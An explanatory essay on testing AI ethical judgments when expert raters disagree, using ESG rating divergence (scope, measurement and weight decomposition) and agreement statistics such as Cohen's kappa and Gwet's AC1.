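# Validating AI ethical judgments when expert human raters systematically disagree

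## What an ethical rating is and why conflicting raters make an AI hard to test

An ethical rating is a judgment about conduct, such as that a company treats its workers badly, a piece of advice is unsafe, or breaking a promise was wrong. Philosophers call this a normative assessment because it compares what someone did with a norm, a standard for what people ought to do. AI systems now make these judgments too. Most are large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The usual way to check their ratings is to compare them with those of human experts, but this works badly when the experts contradict each other.

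### Facts and values in one score

A rater grading a mining company on its emissions, labour record and lobbying needs facts, such as how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the mines released last year, how many workers quit and how much the company paid lobbyists. An auditor with access to the books could settle all of these. But the rater also has to make judgments that an audit can't settle, such as how many tonnes are too many for a mine of that size, whether lobbying against a water law is wrong or just ordinary business, and whether a good safety record makes up for a polluted river.

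Separating the two parts is hard because fact-gathering also involves value choices. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), a detailed study of why company ratings differ, gives the example of a company's labour record: one agency might judge it by workforce turnover and another by the number of labour-related court cases. A mine in a remote town with no other employer could have low turnover and many lawsuits. Both agencies would report a true number, but in choosing what to measure, each would already have taken a view on what treating workers well consists of.

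A small annotation exercise suggests how much harder it is to agree on the value part. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read the same 100 everyday moral dilemmas. Their agreement on what would benefit the person described was 0.92, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On the two questions about which action was preferable, agreement fell to between 0.32 and 0.36, even though the annotators had the consequences written out in front of them. On one of those questions, each pair of annotators picked the same action in only 65 to 68 of the 100 dilemmas. Three annotators is a small sample, and judging what benefits someone also involves values. Still, agreement was much lower when the annotators judged what was right overall than when they judged what was good for one person.

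### ESG ratings

The best-documented case of experts disagreeing about conduct comes from finance. An ESG rating assesses a company's environmental, social and governance performance, and is sold mainly to investors. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) defines it as an opinion or a score on such matters that is based on an established methodology and a defined scale. An analyst is directly involved in producing an "opinion", while a "score" comes from a statistical or algorithmic system without substantial input from an analyst. The output of an LLM that grades companies on its own looks more like a score, but the definition of a score also requires a rule-based methodology, and it is debatable whether a language model has one.

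These ratings go back to the 1980s, when they served a small clientele that included faith-based investors. The market then grew, and large financial data firms bought the pioneers. MSCI, whose main business is stock-market indexes, acquired the early American agency KLD in 2010, and the credit rating firms Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG agency in 2019. *ESG Ratings* (Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 88 percent of investment professionals used ratings from outside agencies. Fund managers use them to pick shares and to market "sustainable" funds. Companies use them to support claims about their good conduct, and some tie executive pay to ESG measures.

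Making a rating takes a lot of data and many choices. Refinitiv, one of the larger agencies, had 700 research analysts and used 630 measures in 2022; S&P Global used 1,000 data points. MSCI grades on seven steps from AAA to CCC, and ISS on twelve from A+ to D-. Others use a scale of 1 to 100, on which 100 can mean excellent conduct or extreme risk, depending on the agency. AI already does some of the work. *Beyond the ESG Data Tsunami*, a student essay by Jalet, describes a firm called SESAMm that uses AI to search news, reports and regulations for company controversies, with human analysts checking the results.

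The agencies don't even agree on what they are rating. ESG quality can mean the company's effect on the world, including its workers, its neighbours and the climate, or it can mean the risk that environmental or social trouble will cost shareholders money. Larcker and colleagues found that most agencies rate the financial risk, while most individual investors probably have the effect on the world in mind. (They quote MSCI's chief executive conceding that ordinary investors don't understand this.) If the mining company poisons a river in a country that never fines polluters, its effect on the world is terrible but its financial risk may be slight, so a competent analyst could give it a low grade for its effect and a decent one for its risk.

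Lawmakers have begun to regulate ESG rating agencies without trying to end the disagreement between them. The EU rules, which have applied since 2 July 2026, make agencies publish their methods, the weights they give to E, S and G, and any use of AI in the rating process, including its known limitations. In the UK, agencies will need authorisation from the financial regulator from 29 June 2028, under final rules covered in Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026). But the EU expressly leaves the choice of methods to the agencies, reasoning that users have different needs and that variety helps competition. It also separates fact from judgment by letting a rated company inspect the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, but not influence the method or the result.

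### Why credit ratings are easier to check

Credit ratings resemble ethical ratings in that an agency studies a company and publishes a grade, but a credit rating concerns only one outcome, default, which is the borrower's failure to pay what it owes. Agencies that rate the same borrowers also reach nearly the same view. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit ratings at 99%. (A correlation of 1, or 100%, means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step; 0 means that they are unrelated.) They calculated that figure only as an illustration, using data published in 1998 and replacing letter grades with whole numbers. A separate comparison from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, found correlations of 94% to 96% among Moody's, S&P and Fitch for 400 firms.

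Correlations between ESG ratings are far lower. Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies, using data from 2014, and found that correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Governance ratings had the lowest average correlation, at 0.30. An investor looking for leading companies may therefore find one that is in the top tenth of one reputable agency's list and below average on another's.

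Credit ratings agree more than ESG ratings partly because standards for financial reporting have had a century to converge and those for ESG reporting have not. Who pays for the ratings can't explain why credit ratings agree so well. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, whereas rated companies pay for credit ratings and can shop around for a favorable one, which should push credit ratings apart, if anything. The bigger reason is that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while ESG performance depends on values that differ between people and change over time. Berg (2025), in a summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the divergence to persist because ESG ratings lack a single measurable outcome.

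When testing a rating, the outcome matters more than whether the raters agree. If all three credit agencies gave the mining company their top grade and it stopped paying its debts a year later, every lender would know the agencies had been wrong, even though they agreed. Given enough borrowers and enough time, one can check a credit model by counting the defaults at each grade, without a panel of experts. Ethical ratings can't be checked this way, because no event comparable to a default shows whether a company is ethical.

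### How people usually test an AI rater

So testers fall back on people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) sets out the standard recipe, which is the same whether the AI rates companies, chatbot answers or moral dilemmas:

1. Collect ratings from several people for each item.
2. Merge them into one "gold label" per item, often by majority vote.
3. Count how often the AI gives the same answer as the label.

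A high count is taken as good performance. According to the same paper, many items may have no gold label when raters disagree on principle or the criteria are ambiguous.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human annotators on 500 short moral scenarios from an existing collection called ETHICS. Three annotators, from a pool of five, judged each scenario, deciding whether an action was morally wrong, whether an excuse for not doing one's duty was reasonable, or which of two options left people better off. The majority verdict became the label, and the count excludes scenarios without a usable majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all matched the label on 88% to 89% of scenarios, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another (88%).

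Machidon and colleagues describe the majority label as a practical point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". Readers can easily forget this once the percentage is in a table. Majority voting also loses information, because with three raters and two possible answers, a 2–1 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. If two analysts pass the mining company and one fails it over its lobbying, the label is "pass". An AI that fails the company over its lobbying is then marked wrong, and so is an AI that fails it because it misread the emissions figure by a factor of a thousand.

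### What a high score could mean

A good match rate with human raters can be taken to show that an AI reproduces a particular rater, that it tracks what the raters have in common, or that its verdicts are right. Which of these claims matters depends on who is relying on the AI. An ESG agency automating its own analysts' work needs only a faithful copy of those analysts. A fund manager who wants the consensus view needs an AI that tracks what the raters share. A citizen who asks whether a mine is run decently needs the right answer.

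A single accuracy score can hide the difference between an AI that sides with a minority expert on contested cases and one that gets obvious cases wrong. Suppose three experts each pass or fail 100 companies. They all agree on 70 and split 2–1 on the other 30, with each expert in the minority ten times. Each expert then matches the majority label on 90 companies, so an AI that copied one expert perfectly would score 90%. An AI that matched the majority on every contested company but got ten obvious ones wrong would also score 90%. An AI that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, higher than any of the three experts whose verdicts determined the labels.

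An AI that copies one rater perfectly can still disagree with the others. In Berg and colleagues' data, the two agencies that agreed most were Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG, with a correlation of 0.71. A perfect copy of Sustainalytics would therefore correlate at no more than 0.71 with any other agency. The same AI could look excellent or mediocre depending on which agency the tester chose for comparison.

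Some evidence suggests that models learn what raters' judgments have in common as well as individual habits. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) studied text labelling in general rather than ethics, with three human coders for each text. The models agreed better with the coders' majority label than with individual coders, by 0.08 on average on a standard agreement scale. Taking a majority vote among the models raised their agreement with individual humans by almost as much, 0.07. We would expect this if part of each coder's labelling is personal quirk, because voting cancels quirks. Some of what remains after the vote could still be wrong.

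Raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Larcker and colleagues report that large companies get higher average ESG ratings than small ones. Large companies may behave better because they have more money to spend on it, or they may just publish more about themselves and be rewarded for that by the agencies. An AI that learned to follow the agencies' common opinion would favour large companies either way, and its match rate would look equally good. A match rate is therefore evidence that the AI is right only if there is some separate reason to think the agencies' common opinion is sound.

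### The sceptical argument

Put together, these difficulties suggest that testing an AI's ethical ratings may be hopeless, and not merely awkward. A sceptic can make the case in four lines:

1. Validation needs a reference, something to compare the AI's verdicts with.
2. For ethical ratings, the only reference is expert judgment.
3. Expert judgments conflict systematically.
4. So validation is impossible.

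Systematic disagreement recurs in a pattern tied to the rater. If experts differed only because they were tired or careless, a tester could collect more ratings and the errors would cancel out. But an analyst who thinks rating agencies shouldn't consider lobbying will leave it out of every rating, so a bigger sample only makes the disagreement easier to see. Berg and colleagues found such patterns in the ESG data, specific to particular agencies and firms, as well as noise.

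The argument applies only to the claim that the AI's verdicts are right, not to the weaker claim that an AI reproduces one named agency's ratings, which can be tested against those ratings. Each premise could be false or only partly true, though the ESG figures make all of them look plausible at first glance. The following sections test the premises in turn, starting with the conflict between agencies, because what a tester can do about it depends on what the agencies disagree about.

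## Three sources of disagreement: scope, measurement and weight

Two agencies can give the mining company different grades for three reasons. One may count its lobbying while the other leaves it out. Both may look at its treatment of workers but measure it differently. Or they may give it the same score on every subject but weight the subjects differently when they add the scores up. Berg and colleagues call these scope divergence, measurement divergence and weight divergence, and they worked out how much of the disagreement between real agencies comes from each.

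They built on *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (2016), in which Chatterji, Durand and colleagues found that well-known raters of companies' social conduct often contradict each other. The disagreement remained when Chatterji and colleagues adjusted for the raters' stated differences in how they defined good conduct. They thought that both the choice of what to measure and inconsistent measurement played a part, but they couldn't tell how much each mattered because they had only a small subset of the underlying data.

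### Making six agencies comparable

Berg and colleagues asked six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) for the data behind their 2014 ratings. The data contained 709 indicators, the individual measurements that an agency combines into a rating. Refinitiv had 282 and Moody's had 38. Some indicators were described in so little detail that the researchers had to interview the agency to find out what they meant.

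They sorted the indicators into 64 categories, creating a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same aspect of conduct. The water category, for example, holds eleven indicators. Refinitiv has separate ones for water use, recycling and discharge, while Moody's has a single one called "Water". If only one agency had an indicator for an aspect, that indicator stayed outside the 64 and counted as its own category. Only ten of the categories, including water, energy, product safety and pay, have indicators from all six agencies. Taxes and lobbying each have indicators from only three.

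An agency's score in a category is the plain average of its indicators there. Berg and colleagues rescaled all scores and ratings to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across companies, so a score of 1.0 is clearly better than average and -1.0 is clearly worse.

Berg and colleagues then used regression to estimate the weights, or how much each category counts towards an agency's overall grade. The regression finds the weights that bring an agency's category scores closest to reproducing its actual ratings of the 924 companies. They ruled out negative weights, since a better score on water shouldn't lower a company's grade. The estimated weights explain 79% to 99% of the variation in ratings, depending on the agency. MSCI has the worst fit, apparently because it uses different weights in different industries. Within a single industry, its fit is well above 90%.

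### Splitting the gap between two ratings

Suppose that two raters, A and B, score the mining company like this:

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Labour | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lobbying | -1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | none |

The weighted sum of the scores is 0.45 for A and 0.38 for B. The gap is only 0.07, so the raters seem to agree.

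To split the gap, one needs a set of common weights for the categories that both raters cover. Berg and colleagues take the parts of both raters' ratings that come from shared categories, put them together for all the companies, and run one regression to find the single set of weights that fits both raters best. Say that this gives 0.45 for emissions and 0.45 for labour. Write *a* and *b* for the two raters' scores in a category, *u* and *v* for the weights that A and B give it, and *w* for the common weight. The parts are then:

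- **Scope:** the sum of *a* × *u* over the categories that only A covers, minus the sum of *b* × *v* over those that only B covers. A alone covers lobbying, so this is -1.0 × 0.2 = -0.20.
- **Measurement:** the sum of (*a* - *b*) × *w* over the shared categories. Emissions contribute (1.0 - 0.2) × 0.45 = 0.36. Labour contributes nothing because the scores are the same.
- **Weight:** the sum of *a* × (*u* - *w*) - *b* × (*v* - *w*) over the shared categories. Emissions contribute 0.06 and labour -0.15, which makes -0.09.

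The parts add up to 0.07. They always add up to the gap, because *w* cancels out between measurement and weight.

So the raters disagree, even though their totals are close. A scores the company much higher on emissions than B does, and this difference is five times as large as the gap between the totals. But A also marks the company down for lobbying and gives less weight to labour, where the company does fairly well. These differences almost cancel out the one over emissions.

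To find out what drives disagreement across all 924 companies, Berg and colleagues measure total disagreement between two agencies as the variance of the gap between their ratings, which is the gap's average squared distance from its mean. Since the gap is a sum of three parts, its variance equals the sum of each part's covariance with the gap. Covariance is high when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Dividing each covariance by the variance gives three shares that add up to 100%. A part that usually narrows the gap between the two ratings gets a negative share.

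### What the agencies disagree about

Six agencies make 15 pairs. On average, measurement accounts for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but the pairs differ a lot:

| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | -10% |
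| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

Some rows add up to 99% or 101% because of rounding. KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use much the same data, so they differ mainly in what they cover. Moody's and Refinitiv have similar ideas of what belongs in an ESG rating but disagree about how well companies do. MSCI is unusual in that scope is the largest part of its disagreement with every other agency. It scores how well a company manages an issue such as water and, separately, how much the issue matters for that company. None of the other agencies has indicators for how much an issue matters.

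The mining company Barrick Gold was one of the 25 companies on which the agencies disagreed most. Refinitiv rated it 0.52 standard deviations above average, and KLD rated it 1.10 below. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Berg and colleagues attributed 0.41 of the gap to scope, 0.77 to measurement and 0.42 to weight, so all three widened it. KLD was harsher overall but gave Barrick the higher score on indigenous rights. The agencies' different scores for remuneration made up about a third of the whole gap. An investor who knows this can read Barrick's pay policy, which is more useful than comparing the two totals.

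The agencies have different priorities, even though weight accounts for only 6% of the variance. KLD gives most weight to climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, and Moody's to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. The 2020 draft also reports that, ignoring direction, measurement moves a company's rating by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, scope by 0.48 and weight by 0.34. Differences in weight therefore matter a good deal for individual companies, but their share of the variance is small because they often offset the other parts, as in the worked example.

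The agencies do agree about some companies. In the same draft, 23 companies were in the bottom fifth of all six agencies' lists and 15 were in the top fifth of all six. If the lists were unrelated, the expected number in each group would be less than one. The agencies agreed closely about Heineken and the Bank of Nova Scotia, and disagreed widely about Barrick, Intel and Philip Morris. Neither industry nor region explained which companies they disagreed about. The sceptic's premise that expert judgments conflict therefore holds for many companies but not all, and a tester can at least check whether an AI recognises the 23 that every agency puts in the bottom fifth.

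### Why agencies score the same thing differently

Rating agencies agree less on narrow questions than on broad ones. The average correlation between their scores is 0.53 for the environment overall, 0.38 for energy, 0.36 for water and 0.04 for taxes. On lobbying, the correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's is negative, so companies that do well with one tend to do badly with the other. Some of these differences probably cancel out when an agency adds up its scores. A tester therefore can't count on finding an agreed answer by asking experts narrower questions, although a question about water use is at least easier to check against documents than one about "the environment".

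Agencies differ even on matters of public record. Two agencies, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, score whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, and their scores correlate at only 0.59. If each agency recorded a yes or no, and each found the roles separate at half of the companies, this correlation would mean that they disagreed on about one company in five. Agencies agree more closely on membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on responsible business, but the correlation is still 0.92, even though the Compact has a list of members.

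Recording even a simple fact involves choices. An agency has to decide when to check who chairs the board, how to treat a chair who stopped being chief executive last month, and what to enter when it finds no information. Berg and colleagues learned from S&P Global that some raters never give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question on their questionnaire blank, whatever it actually does. Two agencies could therefore have the same information about a mine and still score it differently.

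*Peer Groups Matter* (2026) adds another choice, the group of companies an agency compares a firm with. A mine may look clean compared with other mines but dirty compared with software companies. In the three-way split, a difference in comparison groups would probably appear as measurement divergence, even if both agencies used the same emissions figure.

### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence follows a pattern. An agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in the others too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect. It is also known as the halo effect, which psychologists have studied for decades in performance appraisals.

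It is hard to demonstrate because some companies really are good at most things. Berg and colleagues therefore tried to explain the category scores with regressions, adding information step by step:

| What the regression takes into account | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which company it is | 22% |
| The company, plus each agency's general view of it | 38% |
| The company, plus how it does in each category | 47% |
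| All of these | 62% |

The first row allows for companies that every agency rates highly, and the third for cases such as a mine that every agency considers safe but dirty. Adding a term for each combination of company and agency, which captures how favorably that agency rates that company overall, raises the explained share by 16 percentage points over the first row and 15 over the third.

Some of that increase is probably an artefact, because the more than 4,000 extra terms would fit some of the noise in any data of this size. A rough calculation based on ten shared categories, six agencies and 924 companies suggests that noise alone would add 5 to 7 points. That leaves a rater effect of nearly 10 points, which is substantial when the company itself explains only 22%.

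Berg and colleagues also checked how many categories one needs to predict an agency's overall ratings. If all of an agency's scores reflect the same general impression, a few categories should be enough. A tenth of the categories explains 75% of the variation in S&P Global's ratings, but only 13% in MSCI's. General impressions may therefore influence scores much more at some agencies than at others.

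A likely cause is the way agencies divide up the work. Analysts usually specialise in companies rather than topics, so the same person scores a mine's safety record and its lobbying, and a good impression of one may carry over to the other. Unanswered questionnaire items could produce the same pattern without favouritism, because a company that skips one question may well skip others. Berg and colleagues couldn't settle which explanation is right. In either case, the rater effect makes averaging less effective at removing measurement divergence, because averaging works best when errors are random.

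### How far to trust the percentages

The broader the categories used to compare ratings, the more disagreement is attributed to measurement rather than scope. Berg and colleagues point out that if they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope, because the agencies would have had no indicators in common. When they used a coarser list of 26 categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which sets standards for what companies disclose, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%.

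Staff turnover and labour lawsuits are a good example. If both belong to "labour practices", then an agency that uses turnover and one that uses lawsuits are measuring the same thing in different ways. If turnover has its own category, as it does among the 64, the two agencies are covering different things. Nothing about the agencies has changed. Berg and colleagues conclude that the agencies have "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data". This goes a bit far, since many of the indicators in a shared category measure different things, and the 56% is certainly not an estimate of how often agencies get facts wrong. (Whether such disagreement is error at all is a separate question.)

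A different method gives a different ranking. In the 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues also predicted each agency's ratings from another agency's, which explained 34% of the variation on average. They then added variables for scope, measurement and weight, in every order because the variables overlap. Scope and measurement each raised the explained share by 14 to 35 percentage points, depending on the order, while weight raised it by only 1 to 4. Scope and measurement both seem to matter much more than weight for the overall pattern of disagreement, but it is less certain that measurement matters more than scope.

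Weight is also what remains of the gap after subtracting scope and measurement, so its size depends on the choice of common weights. In the worked example, using A's weights as the common ones would have given 0.40 for measurement and -0.13 for weight, while using B's would have given 0.32 and -0.05. The overall conclusion doesn't change here, but small differences in these numbers don't mean much. Shares can also be negative, as weight is in three of MSCI's five pairs, so they shouldn't be read as portions of a whole.

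The data also have limits. Where an agency had no score for a company in some category, Berg and colleagues entered a zero before rescaling, which treats missing information as bad performance. The ratings date from 2014, although measurement was also the largest part of the disagreement when they repeated the analysis for 2017 without KLD. The average correlation also depends on the choice of agencies. Berg and colleagues found 0.61 instead of 0.54 in a 2019 version of the paper that used five agencies.

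### When different coverage is useful

In *The Market for ESG Ratings* (2026), Azarmsa and Shapiro use a mathematical model to argue that low correlations between agencies can be a sign of good ratings, although people often take them as a sign of poor ones.

In the model, an investor is deciding whether to fund a project and cares about two unrelated things, say its pollution and its treatment of workers. The project is either good or bad at each. Two raters sell information about it, and each has limited effort. A rater who puts all of it into one category learns the truth about that category, but one who splits it evenly has a 50% chance of recognising good performance in each. If the raters specialise in different categories, the investor learns the truth about both, but if both raters split their effort, they both miss good performance in a category a quarter of the time.

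The two specialists never make a mistake, but their ratings are uncorrelated because, in this model, a project's pollution is unrelated to how it treats workers. If both specialised in pollution, they would agree perfectly and the investor would learn nothing about the workers. Azarmsa and Shapiro prove that raters agree least when they specialise in different categories, which is also when the investor gets the most information.

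Competition doesn't always lead raters to specialise. In one numerical example, the investor cares so much about both categories that good news about one is never enough to justify investing. A specialist's ratings are then worthless unless the investor also buys the other rater's, so both raters cover both categories. The information is worth about 59 to the investor, compared with 105 if the raters had specialised, even though their ratings agree more closely.

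Azarmsa and Shapiro connect this to the 38% of real disagreement that comes from scope, which they think could reflect useful specialisation. That is possible, but their model doesn't show it. The model assumes that raters report truthfully and publish a separate score for each category, with no overall grade, so it has no weight divergence. Azarmsa and Shapiro also note that most ESG agencies are generalists, with exceptions such as CDP, which focuses on the environment. And some of the 38% comes from MSCI's extra scores for how much an issue matters to a company, which isn't obviously specialisation. In a summary of the paper, they add that ratings can disagree because measurement is noisy, so disagreement isn't always desirable.

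Still, the model is enough to show that we can't judge how good the agencies are from their average correlation of 0.54. Likewise, if an AI differs from an agency because it considered something the agency ignores, its lower match rate isn't evidence that it made a mistake.

### An AI as the seventh rater

The arithmetic works for any rater that produces category scores, so a developer can treat an AI as a seventh agency and split its gap from each human agency in the same way. Suppose that B in the worked example is the AI and A is a human agency. Their totals differ by only 0.07, which a developer could mistake for close agreement. The split shows that the AI doesn't score lobbying and gives the mine a much lower score for emissions than the agency does.

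The scope part, -0.20, comes mostly from the AI's instructions. Perhaps nobody asked the AI to consider lobbying, or it had no documents on the subject. Making the AI better at judging emissions won't change this part, so the developer has to decide whether lobbying belongs in the rating and, if so, tell the AI to cover it and supply the evidence.

To investigate the measurement part, 0.36, a developer can check which emissions figure the AI used, for which year, and which companies it compared the mine with. The AI may have read tonnes as thousands of tonnes, but the agency may also have relied on an outdated company report, in which case the AI is right and the reference rating is wrong. Comparing the AI with several agencies helps to tell which. If its emissions scores are far from every agency's, the error is probably the AI's. If they are far only from KLD's, and KLD's are also far from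 the other agencies', there is less reason to worry. The developer can also check how far the agencies are from each other, because if the AI differs from Moody's only as much as Refinitiv does, that difference is weak evidence of a fault in the AI.

The weight part, -0.09, is about priorities. The people who will use the rating should decide whether labour counts for 30% or 60% of a grade, because more engineering can't answer that question. The simplest solution may be for the AI to score only the categories and for a spreadsheet to apply the client's weights.

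The developer can't separate the three sources of disagreement if the AI outputs only a grade. For each company, the AI has to give the total, the score and weight for each category it considered, and a list of the categories it didn't consider. Zero on the rescaled scores means an average company, so if the AI silently fills its gaps with zeros, the developer will mistake scope divergence for measurement divergence.

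The weights also need checking, because a language model will list weights when asked, whether or not its grades follow them. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models on average rated greenhouse gas emissions as more important to a company's long-term value than human investors did, but such survey answers don't show how much emissions affect a model's grades. A developer can estimate the weights as Berg and colleagues did for the agencies, by collecting the AI's totals and category scores for several hundred companies and running a regression. If the estimated weights differ clearly from those the AI listed, the developer should use the estimated ones for the split and be wary of the AI's explanations of its own grades.

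An AI could also have a rater effect. If it scores all the categories in one answer, it generates the later scores from text that includes the earlier ones, so high early scores might raise the later ones. To test for this, a developer can have the AI score each category in a separate session, with only the relevant documents and without the company's name, and check whether the scores in different categories become less alike.

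The human ratings must come in the same form, which is often the harder requirement. ESG agencies sell category scores to subscribers, though their methods can be opaque. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that regulators should enforce transparency about how agencies measure and combine their data. Outside finance, there may be no category scores at all. Someone who labels a broken promise "wrong" gives a single verdict that doesn't show how much the harm and the dishonesty each counted. To split a disagreement about the promise into scope, measurement and weight, a tester would first have to list such considerations and ask both the human raters and the AI to score each one.

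## How agreement between raters is measured

Match rates and correlations can both mislead. Two raters who pass nearly every company will match most of the time, even if they never agree on which companies to fail. Raters' scores can also correlate perfectly while being a full grade apart on every company. Statisticians have invented dozens of coefficients to deal with such problems, but on the same data one can be near 0 and another near 1.

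### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how closely particular raters match on particular items. Reliability is how closely other raters, or the same raters on another day, would reproduce the ratings. Validity is how well the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure.

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), treat reliability as a precondition for validity. They argue that if raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the rating scheme doesn't suit the material. (With ethical ratings, there is a third possibility, that the raters have different values.) But agreement doesn't guarantee validity, because raters can share a prejudice.

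Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose three analysts all pass a mining company because they rely on its own report, which gives its emissions as a tenth of the true figure. They would pass it again if they repeated the assessment, and so would anyone else who trusted the report. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives a simpler example, an automatic grader that checks answers to a question about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It accepts the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

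Some statisticians use "validity" to mean a rater's agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" to mean agreement with another rater, as in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Under these definitions, comparing an AI with a majority label tests validity only if the label qualifies as a gold standard.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many verdicts are available and how often raters use each one. Two raters who guess at random will agree half the time when there are two verdicts and a third of the time when there are three.

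Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then:

kappa = (*o* - *e*) / (1 - *e*)

The calculation of *e* assumes that each rater keeps their own pass rate but gives verdicts without looking at the companies. Suppose two analysts judge 100 companies. They both pass 60, both fail 20, and each fails 10 that the other passes. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each analyst passes 70% of companies, so the agreement expected by chance, *e*, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52, so the analysts achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

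In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, pairs of annotators picked the same action in about two thirds of the dilemmas, but the agreement coefficient was only about a third because it corrects for chance. If people choose each of two options about equally often, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and two thirds is only a third of the way from 50% to 100%.

Correcting for chance agreement can matter a lot for AI raters. Suppose an AI matches a human's verdict on 88% of scenarios. If each judges half of the scenarios to be wrong, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. If each judges only a tenth of them to be wrong, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.33.

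Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed raters who sort every item into categories. Its basic form treats all disagreements alike, so on a five-point scale, 4 against 5 counts as much as 1 against 5. Cohen later added a weighted version that counts larger gaps more heavily. Both versions correct for chance agreement, which, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes. It comes from a model of what raters would do if they weren't responding to the items, and different models give different coefficients.

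### The prevalence problem

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items get the same verdict. Suppose two raters screen 100 companies for misconduct. Both accept 90, and each flags 5 that the other accepts, so they agree on 90%. But each accepts 95%, so the expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 - 0.905) / 0.095, or about -0.05. The table compares this with a sample in which the raters also agree on 90 companies, but accept about as many as they flag.

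| | Flags are rare | Flags are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 45 |
| Both flag | 0 | 45 |
| Only one flags | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | -0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, yet kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the vets still agreed on 53 dogs but approved about half of the 60, kappa rose to 0.77.

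Critics blame kappa. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that its estimate of chance agreement is calculated from all the ratings, as if every one were a guess. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes this objection and a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very similar.

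Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess only on some items, and that each guess is equally likely to be either verdict. It has the same form as kappa, but for two verdicts it replaces *e* with 2*p*(1 - *p*), where *p* is the average share of items that the two raters accept. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend it for general use. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. However, one evaluator put no trials in the "community" category, and the confidence interval for kappa ran from -1 to 1. The data therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the evaluators could recognise a community trial.

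Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa. They note that 2*p*(1 - *p*) is the probability that two independent raters with the same pass rate will *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more lopsided, even though lopsided verdicts make agreement easier. It can be close to 1 even when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. In the screening example, two raters who each flag five companies must agree on at least 90, and AC1 is 0.89 even at that minimum.

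Kappa seems to be the better guide here, because screening is meant to find the bad companies and the raters found none in common. But ten flags are too few to tell whether the raters are incompetent, and this is mostly a problem with the test's design. A tester who wants to know whether raters can recognise misconduct should include more companies that are likely to have committed some, though the resulting kappa will apply only to that sample and not to the whole market.

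It also helps to report agreement on each verdict separately. For flags, this is twice the number of companies that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both. In the example, it is 0% for flags and 95% for acceptances. For the vets, it was 94% for approvals and 22% for rejections. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* recommends publishing both figures with kappa, the prevalence and the four underlying counts. Another adjusted measure, PABAK, is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is 0.80 for both columns of the table, so it does not show the difference between them.

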